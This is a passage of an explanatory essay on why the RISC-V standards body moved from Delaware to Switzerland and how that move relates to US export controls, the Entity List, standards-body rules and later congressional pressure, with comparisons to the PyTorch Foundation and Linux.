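# RISC-V International's move to Switzerland as a precedent for open technology escaping export controls

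## What is RISC-V, and why did its foundation leave the United States?

RISC-V (pronounced "risk-five") is an open standard for the instructions that a computer processor can carry out. A small team at the University of California, Berkeley began it in 2010, and anyone may build a processor on it without paying a fee. From 2015, the RISC-V Foundation, a non-profit corporation in Delaware, managed the standard. In March 2020, a Swiss association, RISC-V International, was formed to take over that work because members outside the United States feared that American trade restrictions might one day cut them off. People debating export controls have since often cited the move as evidence that a government cannot keep control of a technology whose makers give it away. Some extend the comparison to AI. In *What RISC-V Means for the Future of Chip Development*, Sujai Shivakumar and Julie Heng of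 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compare the debate over RISC-V to the one over open-source AI models, which they expect to keep spreading.

### The standard, the design and the chip

An instruction set architecture, or ISA, is the list of operations that software can tell a processor to perform, together with the pattern of ones and zeros that represents each one. Most of the operations are simple, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program. RISC-V International compares them to the keys of a calculator. A program consists of millions of these instructions, and a program prepared for one ISA will not run directly on a processor built for another. An ISA therefore becomes more valuable as more software is written for it, which explains most of the interest in RISC-V. Its designers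 claim no technical breakthrough and say the ideas in it go back at least 40 years.

An ISA defines the instructions a processor can execute, but it is not a chip or a chip design. RISC-V International likens the specification to a dictionary, which defines words but cannot run a program. To get a processor, engineers have to create an implementation, which is a design for circuits that carry out the instructions. Their choices determine how fast the processor runs and how much power it draws. They may publish the design, keep it secret or, like the start-ups SiFive and Tenstorrent, sell licences to it. A factory then has to manufacture the chip.

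The RISC-V specification is free to read, but turning it into a chip can be very expensive. At the 3-nanometre generation of manufacturing, just verifying that a design works can take thousands of engineers and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to RISC-V International's *High RISC, High Reward* (2025). A Chinese company with free access to RISC-V therefore still needs a chip design and a factory to make it. CSIS notes that when the United States restricted sales of certain advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in 2022, it did not restrict architectures.

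Most laptops and desktops use the x86 ISA, which belongs to Intel and AMD, while almost all mobile devices use Arm, which belongs to the British firm Arm Holdings. Other firms buy processors from the owners or license their technology, as CSIS's *Sustaining Standards Leadership* explains. Licensing can bring long delays as well as fees. Krste Asanović, the Berkeley professor who started RISC-V with two graduate students, recalls start-ups telling him that a contract could take up to two years to sign, "which killed them". A government can also order the owner to stop dealing with a particular customer. RISC-V has no such contract to block, because the specification is public and the Berkeley projects filed no patents on it. A designer in Shenzhen can download it and start work the same day.

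### From a Berkeley lab to a Delaware foundation

The students, Andrew Waterman and Yunsup Lee, needed an instruction set in 2010 for a project they expected to take three months. Waterman wanted to revive DEC Alpha, a nearly defunct commercial architecture, because he thought that writing compilers and operating systems for a new instruction set would cost billions of dollars. Asanović insisted on designing a new one and prevailed on 18 May. The team published its first manual a year later.

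Who paid for RISC-V became a political question in 2019. Most of their laboratory's money came from industry. Intel and Microsoft gave $10 million over five years, and other companies and the State of California also contributed. According to RISC-V International, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, did not fund the ISA itself. DARPA did support some of the early processor designs through a photonics project that partly funded the two students, and from 2013 to 2018 it helped fund a successor laboratory whose researchers built several RISC-V chips. RISC-V International has an interest in making the Pentagon's share look small, but it concedes that DARPA money played "a significant role" in the later development.

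Graduate projects tend to end when the students leave, but by 2015 companies had begun to depend on RISC-V. The group set up the RISC-V Foundation to keep the standard stable and prevent it from splitting into incompatible versions. RISC-V International counts 36 founding members, while Asanović remembers 42, including Google, Nvidia, IBM and Qualcomm.

The Foundation's powers were narrow. Its members developed the specification in working groups, and it licensed the RISC-V trademark for products that complied. It did not own or control the technology, according to *US-based chip-tech group moving to Switzerland over trade curb fears*, a Reuters story carried by the Bangladeshi newspaper Prothom Alo. It also did not distribute processor designs. A company could use the ISA without involving the Foundation, but it would not get the logo or a seat in the working groups.

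A trade restriction could threaten a company's membership in the RISC-V Foundation. Members were still drafting extensions to the standard, and a company shut out of the Foundation would have kept access to everything already published but lost its say over later additions. By late 2019, more than 325 companies and other bodies were paying for membership, including the Chinese firms Alibaba and Huawei.

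### Export controls and the Huawei listing

Export controls are rules on what people may send or disclose abroad. In the United States, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) govern civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. "Technology" includes technical information, so explaining something technical to a foreign colleague can count as an export. Information that its holder has made public without restriction generally falls outside the rules. BIS also keeps the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that it regards as a risk to US security or foreign policy. Anyone supplying them with an item covered by the EAR needs a licence. On 16 May 2019, in *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS added Huawei and 68 of its affiliates outside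 the United States, one of them in Switzerland, and announced a presumption that it would refuse licences. The licence requirement covered even ordinary, non-sensitive goods, as the law firm Covington noted the next day in *Commerce Department Adds Huawei and 68 Huawei Affiliates to Entity List* (2019).

Standards bodies were immediately in trouble. Andrew Updegrove, a lawyer who works for such groups, wrote in *26 Consortia Request Department of Commerce to Exempt Standards Development* (2019) that Huawei took part in more than 400 of them, most with headquarters in the United States. Most let only members into their technical working groups, which made it hard to argue that what engineers told each other there was public. Misjudging whether it was public could bring a penalty of more than $1 million, or prison.

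Some organizations restricted Huawei before checking whether they had to. The Wi-Fi Alliance removed Huawei in May and then readmitted it, Android Authority (2019) reported. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) restricted Huawei employees' work as peer reviewers and editors for its journals, but lifted the restrictions after the government told it that export controls did not apply to its publishing, according to the South China Morning Post.

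On 14 June, 26 consortia asked Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross for a clear exemption and warned him that future standards work might go elsewhere. The RISC-V Foundation was not among the signatories. BIS replied in August with a *General Advisory Opinion Concerning Prohibited Activities in the Standards Setting or Development Context*. Consortium members still needed a licence to share technology covered by the EAR with Huawei in a closed meeting, a private email or a restricted document store. They could share what was already public, and BIS treated draft papers more leniently if the authors meant to publish the contents. Standards lawyers told Reuters that the rules were still confusing. The U.S. Department of Commerce did not issue a rule meant to let American companies work on standards alongside Huawei until June 2020, after RISC-V had moved to Switzerland.

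### The move, step by step

The Foundation planned to leave before the Huawei listing. In November 2018 it was trying to attract Chinese users, and at a conference in Wuzhen it named the head of a new China Advisory Committee (*Dr. Jesse Zhixi Fang Appointed as Chair*, 2018). At its December summit, it told members that it would look for a "neutral" country. Calista Redmond, who became the public face of the move, inherited the plan when she joined from IBM as chief executive in March 2019.

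The board formally chose Switzerland by a unanimous vote in 2019, but hardly anyone outside the foundation noticed until Reuters published an interview with Redmond. The Elec, a Korean trade publication, dates the interview to 25 November 2019.

Several press accounts from those weeks treat the first two steps as one. Mott's *RISC-V Plans to Move From the US to Switzerland* says the Foundation voted at the December 2018 summit to move, and Potoroaca's *The RISC-V standards body is moving to Switzerland* also dates a vote to 2018. The Foundation itself said only that it "first mentioned our intentions to move" at that summit, in text that SemiWiki's *RISC-V Wiki* (2020) reproduced in February 2020. RISC-V International uses the same phrase today. Reuters, which had spoken to Redmond, also separated the December announcement from a formal decision "earlier this year", meaning 2019. The evidence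 therefore better supports 2019 as the date of the decision.

The Huawei listing came five months after the announcement, so it cannot have motivated the original plan, though it may well have made the Foundation more committed to it. Neither Reuters nor the Foundation gives the month of the board's decision, so the board could have voted before or after the listing on 16 May.

RISC-V International's *Amended and Restated Internal Regulations* (2022) date the Swiss articles of association to 6 March 2020. On 17 March the Foundation emailed its members to announce the new association and invite them to join; a Chinese electronics site printed the email in *RISC-V基金会正式宣布:总部迁往瑞士* (2020). The Foundation immediately stopped renewing memberships in the American entity, and from 1 September only members of the Swiss one could take part in member-only activities. In November 2019 the board had seven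 members, all based in North America; by August 2020 the new association had named 16, according to Dahad's *One on One with RISC-V CTO Mark Himelstein* (2020).

### Insurance or evasion?

Redmond told Reuters that the Foundation's international work had faced no restrictions and that she did not yet see a "credible threat" of any. She called the move "an insurance policy". Members around the world, whom she would not name, had said they would be "a lot more comfortable" with a body incorporated outside the United States.

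According to the email of March 2020, some companies had cited possible disruption as a reason to hold back investment in RISC-V. Lars Reger, chief technology officer of NXP, a Dutch chipmaker and Foundation member, gave some independent support for this. He told Reuters that customers were asking where the technology in NXP's chips came from, because they did not want a future trade dispute to cut them off. In the text on SemiWiki, the Foundation also worried that if a government limited who could collaborate, the excluded firms might develop a rival version, which would make the standard much less useful to everyone.

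Republicans in Congress criticized the move. Representative Mike Gallagher of Wisconsin accused the Chinese Communist Party of trying to get around American export controls to support Huawei. Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas called a move to keep Chinese members "short-sighted at best", and "completely outrageous" if public money had helped develop the technology. But a DARPA spokesman told Reuters that the agency had meant the RISC-V work it funded to be available to companies and academics around the world, which considerably weakens Cotton's complaint about public money. Members of Congress made firmer demands about RISC-V in 2023.

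William Reinsch, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under President Clinton, said that if the government clamps down too tightly, companies will choose to go overseas. Huawei welcomed Switzerland as "a neutral venue for open source development".

The Foundation formally answered the charge of evasion by saying that the move "does not circumvent any existing restrictions, but rather alleviates uncertainty going forward". Greater Zurich Area, the region's business promotion agency, instead described the move as "aimed at circumventing Trump's Chinese embargo". That is thin evidence, since the agency was summarising a newspaper and wrote as if Washington had banned all supplies of US technology to China, when the Entity List applies only to named organisations. CSIS's view that the organisation moved to avoid potential breaches of US sanctions against Huawei and other Chinese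 members deserves more weight. However, it only partly fits the chronology, because the Foundation had announced its intention to move before Huawei was added to the Entity List.

Redmond and Cotton disagreed less about the facts than their language suggests. Redmond never denied that the move was meant to keep foreign members involved if Washington tightened its rules, which is roughly what Cotton objected to. They disagreed about whether preparing for a restriction that does not yet exist amounts to evading it.

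The Foundation was mostly right on the narrower claim about existing restrictions, since no US rule singled out RISC-V. The claim is doubtful for its working groups, because Huawei was a member and the BIS opinion of August 2019 could have applied to any covered technology that members shared with it in private. The Foundation described those groups as non-confidential, which would have helped its case under the opinion. Moving its headquarters would not have helped if Updegrove was right when he told Reuters that the limits on passing US-origin technology to Chinese companies would apply wherever the Foundation was based.

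## What did the move change in law, and what did it leave as it was?

The move changed the organisation's legal position but not the technology's. US export controls mostly depend on where a technology comes from, whether it is public, who transfers it and who receives it. Moving the foundation affected these factors only where the foundation itself was transferring something. The move did affect the US government's other legal powers, because the government can give direct orders to a Delaware corporation more easily than to a Swiss association.

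### The published specification

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can regulate a technology only if it is "subject to the EAR", the Export Administration Regulations. Section 734.3, in BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (part 734), covers everything in the United States, whatever its origin, and everything of US origin "wherever located". On that test alone, the rules would cover an instruction set from Berkeley whether it was in Zurich or Delaware.

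The same section excludes "published" information and software from the EAR. Under section 734.7, this means available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", and posting something on an open website is enough. The publisher does not have to check who downloads it. The Entity List restricts only items subject to the EAR, so Huawei can read the published RISC-V manual without a licence.

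All this was true before the move, so the specification did not need to go to Switzerland to escape the EAR. The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contains the same exclusion, and Berkeley had been publishing the specification for years by then. The regulations of RISC-V International list six manuals that the university issued as technical reports between 2011 and 2016.

But BIS can narrow the exclusion. It still controls some published encryption software and files posted online that a machine can use to make a gun. A future rule could add another exception.

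### Unpublished technology, people and products

If an engineer in California explains unpublished, controlled technology to a Chinese colleague in the same office, section 734.13 treats this as a "deemed export" to China, based on the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. Section 734.14 has a matching rule for disclosures abroad, so someone in Zurich who passes US-origin technology to a Chinese citizen is generally re-exporting it to China.

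Whether an export needs a licence depends on the technology, the destination and the recipient. Much low-level technology can go to most companies without a licence, but companies on the Entity List are an exception. Cremean (2025) points out in *AI Export Controls* that a US-origin item remains subject to controls on particular users and uses even if it is not on the Commerce Department's control list.

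Under section 734.9, a foreign-made chip can also be subject to the EAR if certain US technology or software was used to design or make it, or if the factory depends on equipment derived from US technology. Running RISC-V instructions does not by itself bring a chip under these rules, since the published specification is not subject to the EAR. RISC-V International's move to Switzerland did not change whether a chip meets either condition.

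Other controls apply to US persons rather than to items. Section 734.5 covers certain activities of US persons "wherever located", including support for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles, and some military-intelligence users. Section 744.6 gives the details. In October 2022, BIS also restricted US persons from servicing certain chipmaking equipment in China, as Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explained in January 2024. These controls don't cover ordinary work on a general-purpose instruction set, but controls of this kind could be extended to it, and they can apply even when the information involved is public.

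The move changed the foundation's legal status, because a Delaware corporation is a US person and a Swiss association is not. An American engineer who works with the association is still a US person in any country.

### Closed meetings

The serious uncertainty in 2019 was whether export controls covered what engineers told each other before a standard was published. In their June letter, the 26 consortia said they did not know whether these exchanges were exempt because anyone could usually join the consortia and use the finished standard.

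In August, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that existing provisions "suffice" for standards bodies, according to the American National Standards Institute's *Commerce Department Extends Waiver to US Companies for Limited Business with Huawei* (2019). The advisory opinion BIS issued at the same time kept the licence requirement for closed meetings in both international standards organisations and consortia.

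How far this affected RISC-V is debatable. In *RISC-V Foundation Says Goodbye to the United States*, Updegrove wrote that the foundation's work in progress raised no Entity List concerns because all of it was publicly visible, as in an open-source software project. The association's current regulations partly support him, since members' contributions are not confidential unless the board decides otherwise for a particular group. But contributions that are not confidential may still go unpublished. A proposal made on a members' call becomes public only when someone posts it, and an informal remark may never appear in the minutes. The risk was therefore probably small, and greatest in private conversations around the formal work.

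BIS replaced the opinion with a new rule on 18 June 2020. The rule let companies share technology with Huawei in a standards body without a licence if they would not have needed one before Huawei's listing, the U.S. Department of Commerce said. This covered technology that was not on the control list or was on it only for anti-terrorism reasons, according to DLA Piper's *US Department of Commerce clears Huawei to participate in international standards organizations* (2020).

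The standards body also had to qualify. Gesmer Updegrove's *Department of Commerce Announces Safe Harbor for Huawei Participation in Standards Development* (2020) explains that a body needed open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The firm complained that BIS had borrowed this definition from a circular on government procurement. A body could be based in any country, so moving to Switzerland made qualifying neither easier nor harder.

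The 2020 rule did not solve the problem. BIS later acknowledged in the Federal Register (2024) that US companies had stopped sharing information in standards bodies, partly because companies on the Entity List other than Huawei were taking part. Standards bodies had also begun to see the United States as "a less than ideal place to hold standards meetings". This is good evidence that the worry behind RISC-V's move was widespread, though the move did not remove the legal cause of that worry.

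In September 2022, BIS dropped the definition of a standards body and based the permission on the activity instead. Companies could share low-level technology and software, and some cryptography, if they intended to publish the resulting standard. The permission also extended beyond Huawei to other companies listed under the main Entity List provision. It did not cover the more than 400 entities that BIS had added under other provisions since June 2020, so Redmond was too optimistic when he later wrote that the rule had "resolved" the issue.

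BIS closed most of the remaining gap on 18 July 2024. Under section 734.10, low-level technology released for standards work is no longer subject to the EAR, whoever receives it, provided the standard is published or the participants intend to publish it. BIS also said a membership fee does not stop material from counting as published, as long as any interested member of the public can pay and join. An October 2024 amendment extended the exclusion to some space technology, and the exclusion was still in force in August 2026.

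An American who explains how to design a chip that BIS controls on national-security grounds still needs a licence, even when doing so in a standards meeting.

### An example: drafting an extension

Suppose an engineer from a US chip company, an engineer from Huawei and the association's staff want to add instructions to RISC-V. The technology is low-level, and they intend to publish the result. They begin with a closed video call, in which the American explains an unpublished idea. Later they post a draft on a public website.

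| Date | American explains the idea to Huawei in the closed call | American posts the draft publicly |
|---|---|---|
| Before 16 May 2019 | No licence needed | Outside the EAR |
| 16 May 2019 to 17 June 2020 | Licence needed | Outside the EAR |
| 18 June 2020 to 8 September 2022 | No licence needed if the association meets the definition of a standards body | Outside the EAR |
| 9 September 2022 to 17 July 2024 | No licence needed | Outside the EAR |
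| Since 18 July 2024 | Outside the EAR | Outside the EAR |

Every entry would be the same if the association were still in Delaware. The American benefited in 2020 from the June rule, not from the move in March.

If the association's staff had forwarded the American's unpublished notes to Huawei in early 2020, they would have needed a US licence whether they sent them from Delaware, as an export, or from Switzerland, as a re-export. The Entity List does not restrict the Huawei engineer's own suggestions, because it applies only to what goes to Huawei.

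If the American emails Huawei privately after the draft is public and adds something new, the rules for the closed call apply to the addition because it is unpublished.

If the idea draws on more sensitive technology that needs a licence for China, the American would need that licence to explain it in the closed call, whichever period in the table applies. But unclassified technology is generally no longer subject to the EAR once its owner makes it freely available to everyone. A company may therefore need a licence to tell one Chinese engineer something that it could lawfully publish.

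### Which powers did Washington lose?

Updegrove and CSET seem to disagree about how much the move mattered. Updegrove wrote that operating abroad "would not avoid Entity List issues at all", since US-origin technology stays covered anywhere. CSET argues that the move "severely limits" the government's options. In CSET's view, BIS cannot restrict the publication of the standard or Chinese companies' involvement, and its only clear option is to restrict US firms' participation. CSIS also says options are limited because the organisation is abroad.

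The text of the EAR supports Updegrove on US-origin technology, but he overlooks foreign technology that passes through the United States. If a Dutch engineer sends an unpublished idea to the foundation's server in the United States, the idea becomes an item in the United States, and sending it on to Huawei is an export. If the server is in Zurich, the idea generally stays outside the EAR, unless controlled US technology accounts for more than 25 percent of its value. A move abroad can therefore take some foreign contributions out of US jurisdiction. But this depends on where the servers and meetings are, and an organisation can change its legal seat without moving either.

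CSET overstates what BIS lost under the rules that already existed. BIS could not have stopped even a Delaware foundation from publishing the specification in 2019, because published technology was excluded from export controls. It would first have had to write an exception to that exclusion, as it did for computer files for making guns. CSET also gives too little weight to US-origin technology. BIS could narrow the 2024 exclusion for standards work and again require licences for unpublished American contributions, without writing a new rule about US persons.

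CSET's argument is stronger for rules that Washington might write in future. With a new rule in place, BIS could have told a Delaware foundation to stop publishing certain extensions or to keep Huawei out of its working groups, and penalised it for refusing. The Swiss association is harder to command because BIS would have to act mainly through its American participants and any US technology they supplied. Investigating the association would also be harder, because section 734.11 requires BIS officials abroad to act with "due care" and follow local law as far as possible.

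I think both positions are largely right, because Updegrove described the law as it stood and CSET described what the government could do next. Updegrove also attributed the move partly to "uncertainty about what may happen next".

The Treasury Department imposes sanctions under a separate power, mainly the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. Ron Oleynik, a trade lawyer at Holland & Knight, explained in The China Project's *U.S. restriction on Chinese use of open-source microchip tech would be hard* that sanctions prevent transactions with particular persons, while export controls stop particular technologies from leaving the country. He thought Washington could try sanctions to limit Chinese access to RISC-V, since export controls generally do not apply to open technology.

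The legal seat matters more for US Treasury sanctions. If the Treasury had blocked dealings with a Chinese member, a Delaware foundation would have had to stop dealing with that member. A Swiss association has no such general duty, but its American members would, and the association could face penalties if it caused them to break the rules.

The move left the organisation more exposed to sanctions and the Entity List. The Treasury can block a foreign organisation's property and forbid Americans to deal with it, and BIS can put one on the Entity List, which is not meant for US persons. Either step would be drastic against a standards body with many American members. Sanctions would also be a poor way to suppress the specification itself, because the Act largely exempts information and publications.

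### Swiss law and the remaining American ties

Swiss law now governs the association's regulations and any disputes about them. The board appoints a director resident in Switzerland only if Swiss law or tax rules require one, and it can amend the regulations with an 80 percent vote. The regulations have an article on competition law but no clause on export controls, although Redmond says that the association's policies comply with them. The regulations also do not exclude companies on the Entity List. Two of these, Huawei and Phytium, had seats on the board in September 2025, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Warner (2025).

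Switzerland has its own export controls. Its Goods Control Act requires licences for some civilian goods and technology with military uses, based largely on lists Switzerland agrees with other countries, including the United States. Like the EAR, these controls generally exempt technology that is already public. Under the Embargo Act, the Swiss government can also adopt sanctions imposed by the United Nations or by Switzerland's main trading partners, as it did with the European Union's sanctions on Russia in 2022. The US Entity List does not automatically apply in Switzerland, but a future Swiss government could restrict the association. Complying with Swiss law also does not excuse anyone from complying with the EAR.

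The association also still depends on Americans. Its members include US companies, and it develops its specifications on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. In 2018, before the move, the RISC-V Foundation announced a partnership with the Linux Foundation, an American non-profit that supports open-source projects. The regulations don't require the association to avoid American staff, contractors or hosting companies, all of which are subject to US law. If the US government ordered a US host to drop the project, members could move the public files elsewhere, since anyone may copy them, but replacing American engineers would be harder.

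## Has the move kept RISC-V out of reach of US controls?

As of December 2026, the United States does not appear to have imposed any export control aimed at RISC-V, and Chinese companies still sit on the board of RISC-V International. But the move to Switzerland is probably not the main reason. Members of Congress have mostly asked for limits on what Americans may do, which the US government could impose wherever the association is based. American organisations that never moved have also admitted Chinese companies. The Commerce Department explained its caution by saying that a control might hurt American firms.

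### What Washington has tried

Congress returned to RISC-V in the autumn of 2023. Michael McCaul, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, told Reuters that China was "abusing RISC-V" to get around American dominance in chip design, according to HotHardware's *RISC-V Issues Open Standards Warning As US Lawmakers Mull Restrictions*. Calista Redmond of RISC-V International replied that RISC-V was no different from other open standards such as Ethernet, TechCentral reported.

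On 1 November, a bipartisan group of lawmakers wrote to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2023). They argued that the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 already allowed her to require US persons to get a licence before working with China on RISC-V or any other instruction set. This would stop companies from passing on expertise without approval and show the government who was working with whom. The lawmakers suspected that RISC-V International had moved to Switzerland to avoid US restrictions, but their proposal did not require it to move back.

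The Commerce Department replied in April 2024 that it was reviewing the risks and whether its powers could "effectively address any potential concerns", according to *US reviews risks of China’s use of RISC-V chip technology*, a Reuters story published by Free Malaysia Today. The department also said it would have to be careful not to harm US companies in international RISC-V groups. Earlier controls on 5G technology had kept American firms out of standards work that included Chinese firms.

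Three months later, in July 2024, BIS took low-level standards work out of the EAR. The change made it easier for American engineers to work with Huawei in the association's groups, though it was not specific to RISC-V.

Some observers still expected a crackdown. Ansgar Baums of the consultancy Sinolytics said in April 2025 that it would be "pretty easy to do": Washington could disrupt open-source projects by putting their main Chinese contributors on the Entity List (Export Compliance Daily's *Expect US Export Control 'Crackdown' on Open Source Tech, Consultant Says* (2025)). This tactic worked against Huawei in 2019, but the 2024 exclusion would make it harder now. In 2025, American companies sat on the RISC-V board alongside two companies on the list, Huawei and the Chinese processor company Phytium.

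On 30 September 2025, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, wrote to BIS with concerns about RISC-V International, including its move to Switzerland and its growing Chinese membership (Warner, 2025). He asked BIS to consider using its deemed-export powers when US firms contribute to projects that listed Chinese companies help to govern. He also wanted BIS to identify open-source and standards bodies in important fields and advise US companies on whether to take part in them.

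Warner objected to corporate-run membership bodies, some of which he thought were closer to cartels than to open-source projects. In his press release, *Warner Pushes Trump Administration to Address U.S. Companies Enabling PRC Technology Advances* (2025), he encouraged BIS to keep treating most open source as outside the EAR.

Deemed-export rules are poorly suited to restricting collaboration with Chinese engineers on RISC-V. They would apply to a Huawei engineer visiting California, but one joining a call from Shenzhen would fall under the ordinary export rules. BIS would also have to narrow the exclusions for published material and standards work before Warner's proposal could have much effect.

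BIS does not seem to have answered Warner publicly. In 2026, Washington concentrated on chips instead. In July, the Senate was preparing to add three bills on AI chips and chipmaking equipment to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), an article on Senator Jim Banks's website. On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to certain data centres abroad, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). The House Select Committee on the CCP, which had published the RISC-V letter three years earlier, welcomed the rule in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting to Access America's Most Advanced* (2026) as a way to stop Chinese AI firms from using those chips remotely.

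### Who belongs to RISC-V International now?

CSIS says membership grew from 236 in 2019 to more than 4,600 in 2025, but the two figures probably don't count the same thing, so they may exaggerate the move's success. The 2025 figure includes individuals as well as organisations, and the Foundation already had more than 325 paying members by late 2019.

Organisations have joined much more slowly since the move. In October 2026, Kuai Keji, a Chinese technology news site, reported that the association's public directory listed 89 Chinese and 87 American organisations, together 42 percent of the total, which implies about 420 organisations. If the counts are comparable, the Foundation grew from about 40 members to more than 325 in four years in Delaware, and the association has added about a hundred in more than six years in Switzerland. The move could still have helped, because some Chinese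 members might have left if the organisation had stayed in Delaware.

The board has changed more than the membership. In November 2019, all board members were based in North America. In 2025, Warner wrote that Chinese firms held "nearly half" the seats, while CSIS described the board as split among the United States, China and Europe, with the United States slightly ahead.

The current board fits CSIS's description better. On 24 November 2026, RISC-V International's website listed 22 directors. Nine worked for American companies, if Tenstorrent counts as American, and six for Chinese companies or institutes. Huawei and Phytium still had seats. The other seven directors came from Europe, Taiwan and Brazil.

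The list does not show who was on the board in September 2025, so Warner may have been right when he wrote. Or he may have meant the premier members, the association's top tier. CSIS counted 24 of them, 12 Chinese and 9 American.

Andrew Moore, the association's marketing director, said in March 2026 that about a third of the membership as a whole was from Asia, a third from the Americas and a third from Europe. On any of these counts, China has far more say than in 2019 but not a majority.

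### China's support for RISC-V

Chinese companies have a strong reason to want an instruction set that no foreign owner can withhold. According to CSIS, the Chinese government encourages chip designers to use RISC-V, mainly in Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. An alliance of local start-ups had 173 members by mid-2023. That year, nine leading chip designers, including Alibaba's chip unit, agreed to share RISC-V patents. In March 2025, Reuters reported that the government planned to issue national guidance promoting RISC-V chips.

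Chinese engineers also help write the standard. On 31 August 2026, the association's board approved an extension for protecting memory, and a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong University had led the work on it, according to Kuai Keji. An American who works on the standard therefore benefits from Chinese engineers' work as well as helping them.

Chinese companies are now building fast processors on RISC-V. Alibaba's XuanTie C950 runs at up to 3.2 gigahertz, and Kuai Keji says engineers have adapted AI models with around 100 billion parameters to run on it. The Beijing Open-Source Chip Research Institute has developed another processor, XiangShan, with the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

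It is hard to say how far this has reduced China's dependence on foreign technology. Many of the impressive figures come from people with a stake in them. The lawmakers' 2023 letter says that China accounted for half of all RISC-V chips shipped in 2022. According to its footnotes, that number comes from an article by Ni Guangnan, a Chinese engineer who has long promoted RISC-V. Kuai Keji also cites Ni for the claim that RISC-V now has 25 percent of the world processor market. A less bullish forecast in RISC-V International's *RISC-V Annual Report 2025* (2026) has the share rising from 2.5 percent in 2021 to 33.7 percent in 2031. In The Washington Times (2025), the commentator Jared Whitley wrote that Chinese state bodies had put at least $50 million into RISC-V projects by 2023 and that start-ups had raised more than $1.1 billion, but he gave no source for either number.

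The RISC-V business is also still expensive. Nuclei, a Chinese RISC-V designer backed by Xiaomi, began the process of going public in September 2026 while spending more on research than it earned in revenue, according to DIGITIMES's *Xiaomi-backed Nuclei Sys tests public markets with RISC-V expansion still costly* (2026). CSIS thinks RISC-V will need at least ten years to compete with x86 and Arm in mainstream consumer electronics. China has a credible alternative to foreign instruction sets but has not replaced them.

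### Would it help to keep Americans out?

The lawmakers mainly complained that American expertise was being "funneled to the PRC" through the association. They pointed to China's growing membership and to reports that American engineers did much of the work.

CSIS replies that the working groups don't handle that kind of expertise. Companies agree there on what an instruction should do, then compete to build processors that carry it out, using designs they keep private. If Washington forced American firms out, development would go on without them, and they would have to follow a standard they could no longer influence or pay for a proprietary one. CSET adds that start-ups might leave the United States, or incorporate elsewhere from the start, to keep taking part. Nigel Cory of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, another Washington think tank, also thought a ban would hurt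 only American innovation (Export Compliance Daily, *Don’t Restrict US Participation in RISC-V Chip Standards Talks, ITIF Says*, 2024).

The disagreement is over how much engineers reveal when they discuss a specification. CSIS is right that a company can propose an instruction without disclosing its designs. But an engineer who explains why a proposal would be slow in practice may teach colleagues something that never appears in the manual. The lawmakers could have built a strong argument on this, but their letter gives no example of it and relies on membership lists, which show who took part but not what they learned.

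Serge Leef, a DARPA programme manager whom CSIS quotes, argued instead that RISC-V might save China "20 years of engineering". If so, most of the saving would come from the specification and the software written for it, which are already public. A licence requirement for Americans would not end China's access to them. It could slow future extensions, but Chinese engineers are already leading some of that work. CSIS has the better case unless someone can show that valuable know-how is reaching China through the working groups.

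### Why has Washington held back?

Existing US export rules don't cover the standard because it is published, and this would be true whether RISC-V International were based in Switzerland or Delaware. But publication doesn't explain why BIS has made no new rule, since the lawmakers proposed restricting people rather than the standard itself.

The lawmakers asked BIS to restrict American participants, and RISC-V International's base in Switzerland cannot explain why BIS did not do so. CSET says it does, but even if CSET is right that BIS can now restrict only American participants, that option was still available.

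The interests of American firms explain this much better. Nvidia shipped a billion RISC-V cores in 2024, according to RISC-V International, and CSIS says Qualcomm has shipped more than 650 million. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all have directors on the board. In 2024, the Commerce Department cited harm to US companies as a reason for caution, and the standards rule that BIS issued that July was consistent with this.

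CSET also suggests that the US had no urgent need to act. US controls on computing focus on specialised AI chips, which usually use instruction sets designed by their makers. CSET wrote in January 2024 that RISC-V "doesn't present a threat, yet", though it expected this to change if ordinary processors became fast enough to fall under the controls. The argument has weakened since then. Krste Asanović wrote in the association's annual report that almost every new AI accelerator project he had seen in 2025 used RISC-V. He is one of RISC-V's inventors and so not a neutral source, but Nvidia is also adapting CUDA, the software that runs its AI chips, to work with RISC-V processors.

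### PyTorch and Linux

If being based in Switzerland protected RISC-V, similar organisations in the United States should have come under more pressure to exclude Chinese companies. The PyTorch Foundation is a good test. It oversees PyTorch, a widely used open-source toolkit for building AI models, and its charter places it under the US-based Linux Foundation. Warner named it in the same letter as RISC-V.

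Huawei already had a seat on the PyTorch Foundation's governing board, as the foundation announced in *Huawei joins PyTorch*. On 8 September 2026, almost a year after Warner's letter, Alibaba Cloud and the chip company Cambricon joined at the highest membership level and Ant Group joined at a lower one, according to the Linux Foundation's *Alibaba Cloud, Ant Group, Cambricon and Huawei Come Together in Shanghai* (2026). The Stack's *PyTorch Foundation adds Chinese tech trio as members* reported that Alibaba Cloud and Cambricon also got board seats. The foundation's US base has so far not kept out Chinese companies, even those a senator has complained about by name.

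Linux shows what an American base can cost. On 18 October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior developer of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, announced that he had removed several people from its list of maintainers. These are the developers who look after particular parts of the code. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, confirmed that close to a dozen maintainers with Russian ties had lost their positions, according to The Insider's *I’m Finnish. Did you think I'd be supporting Russian aggression?*

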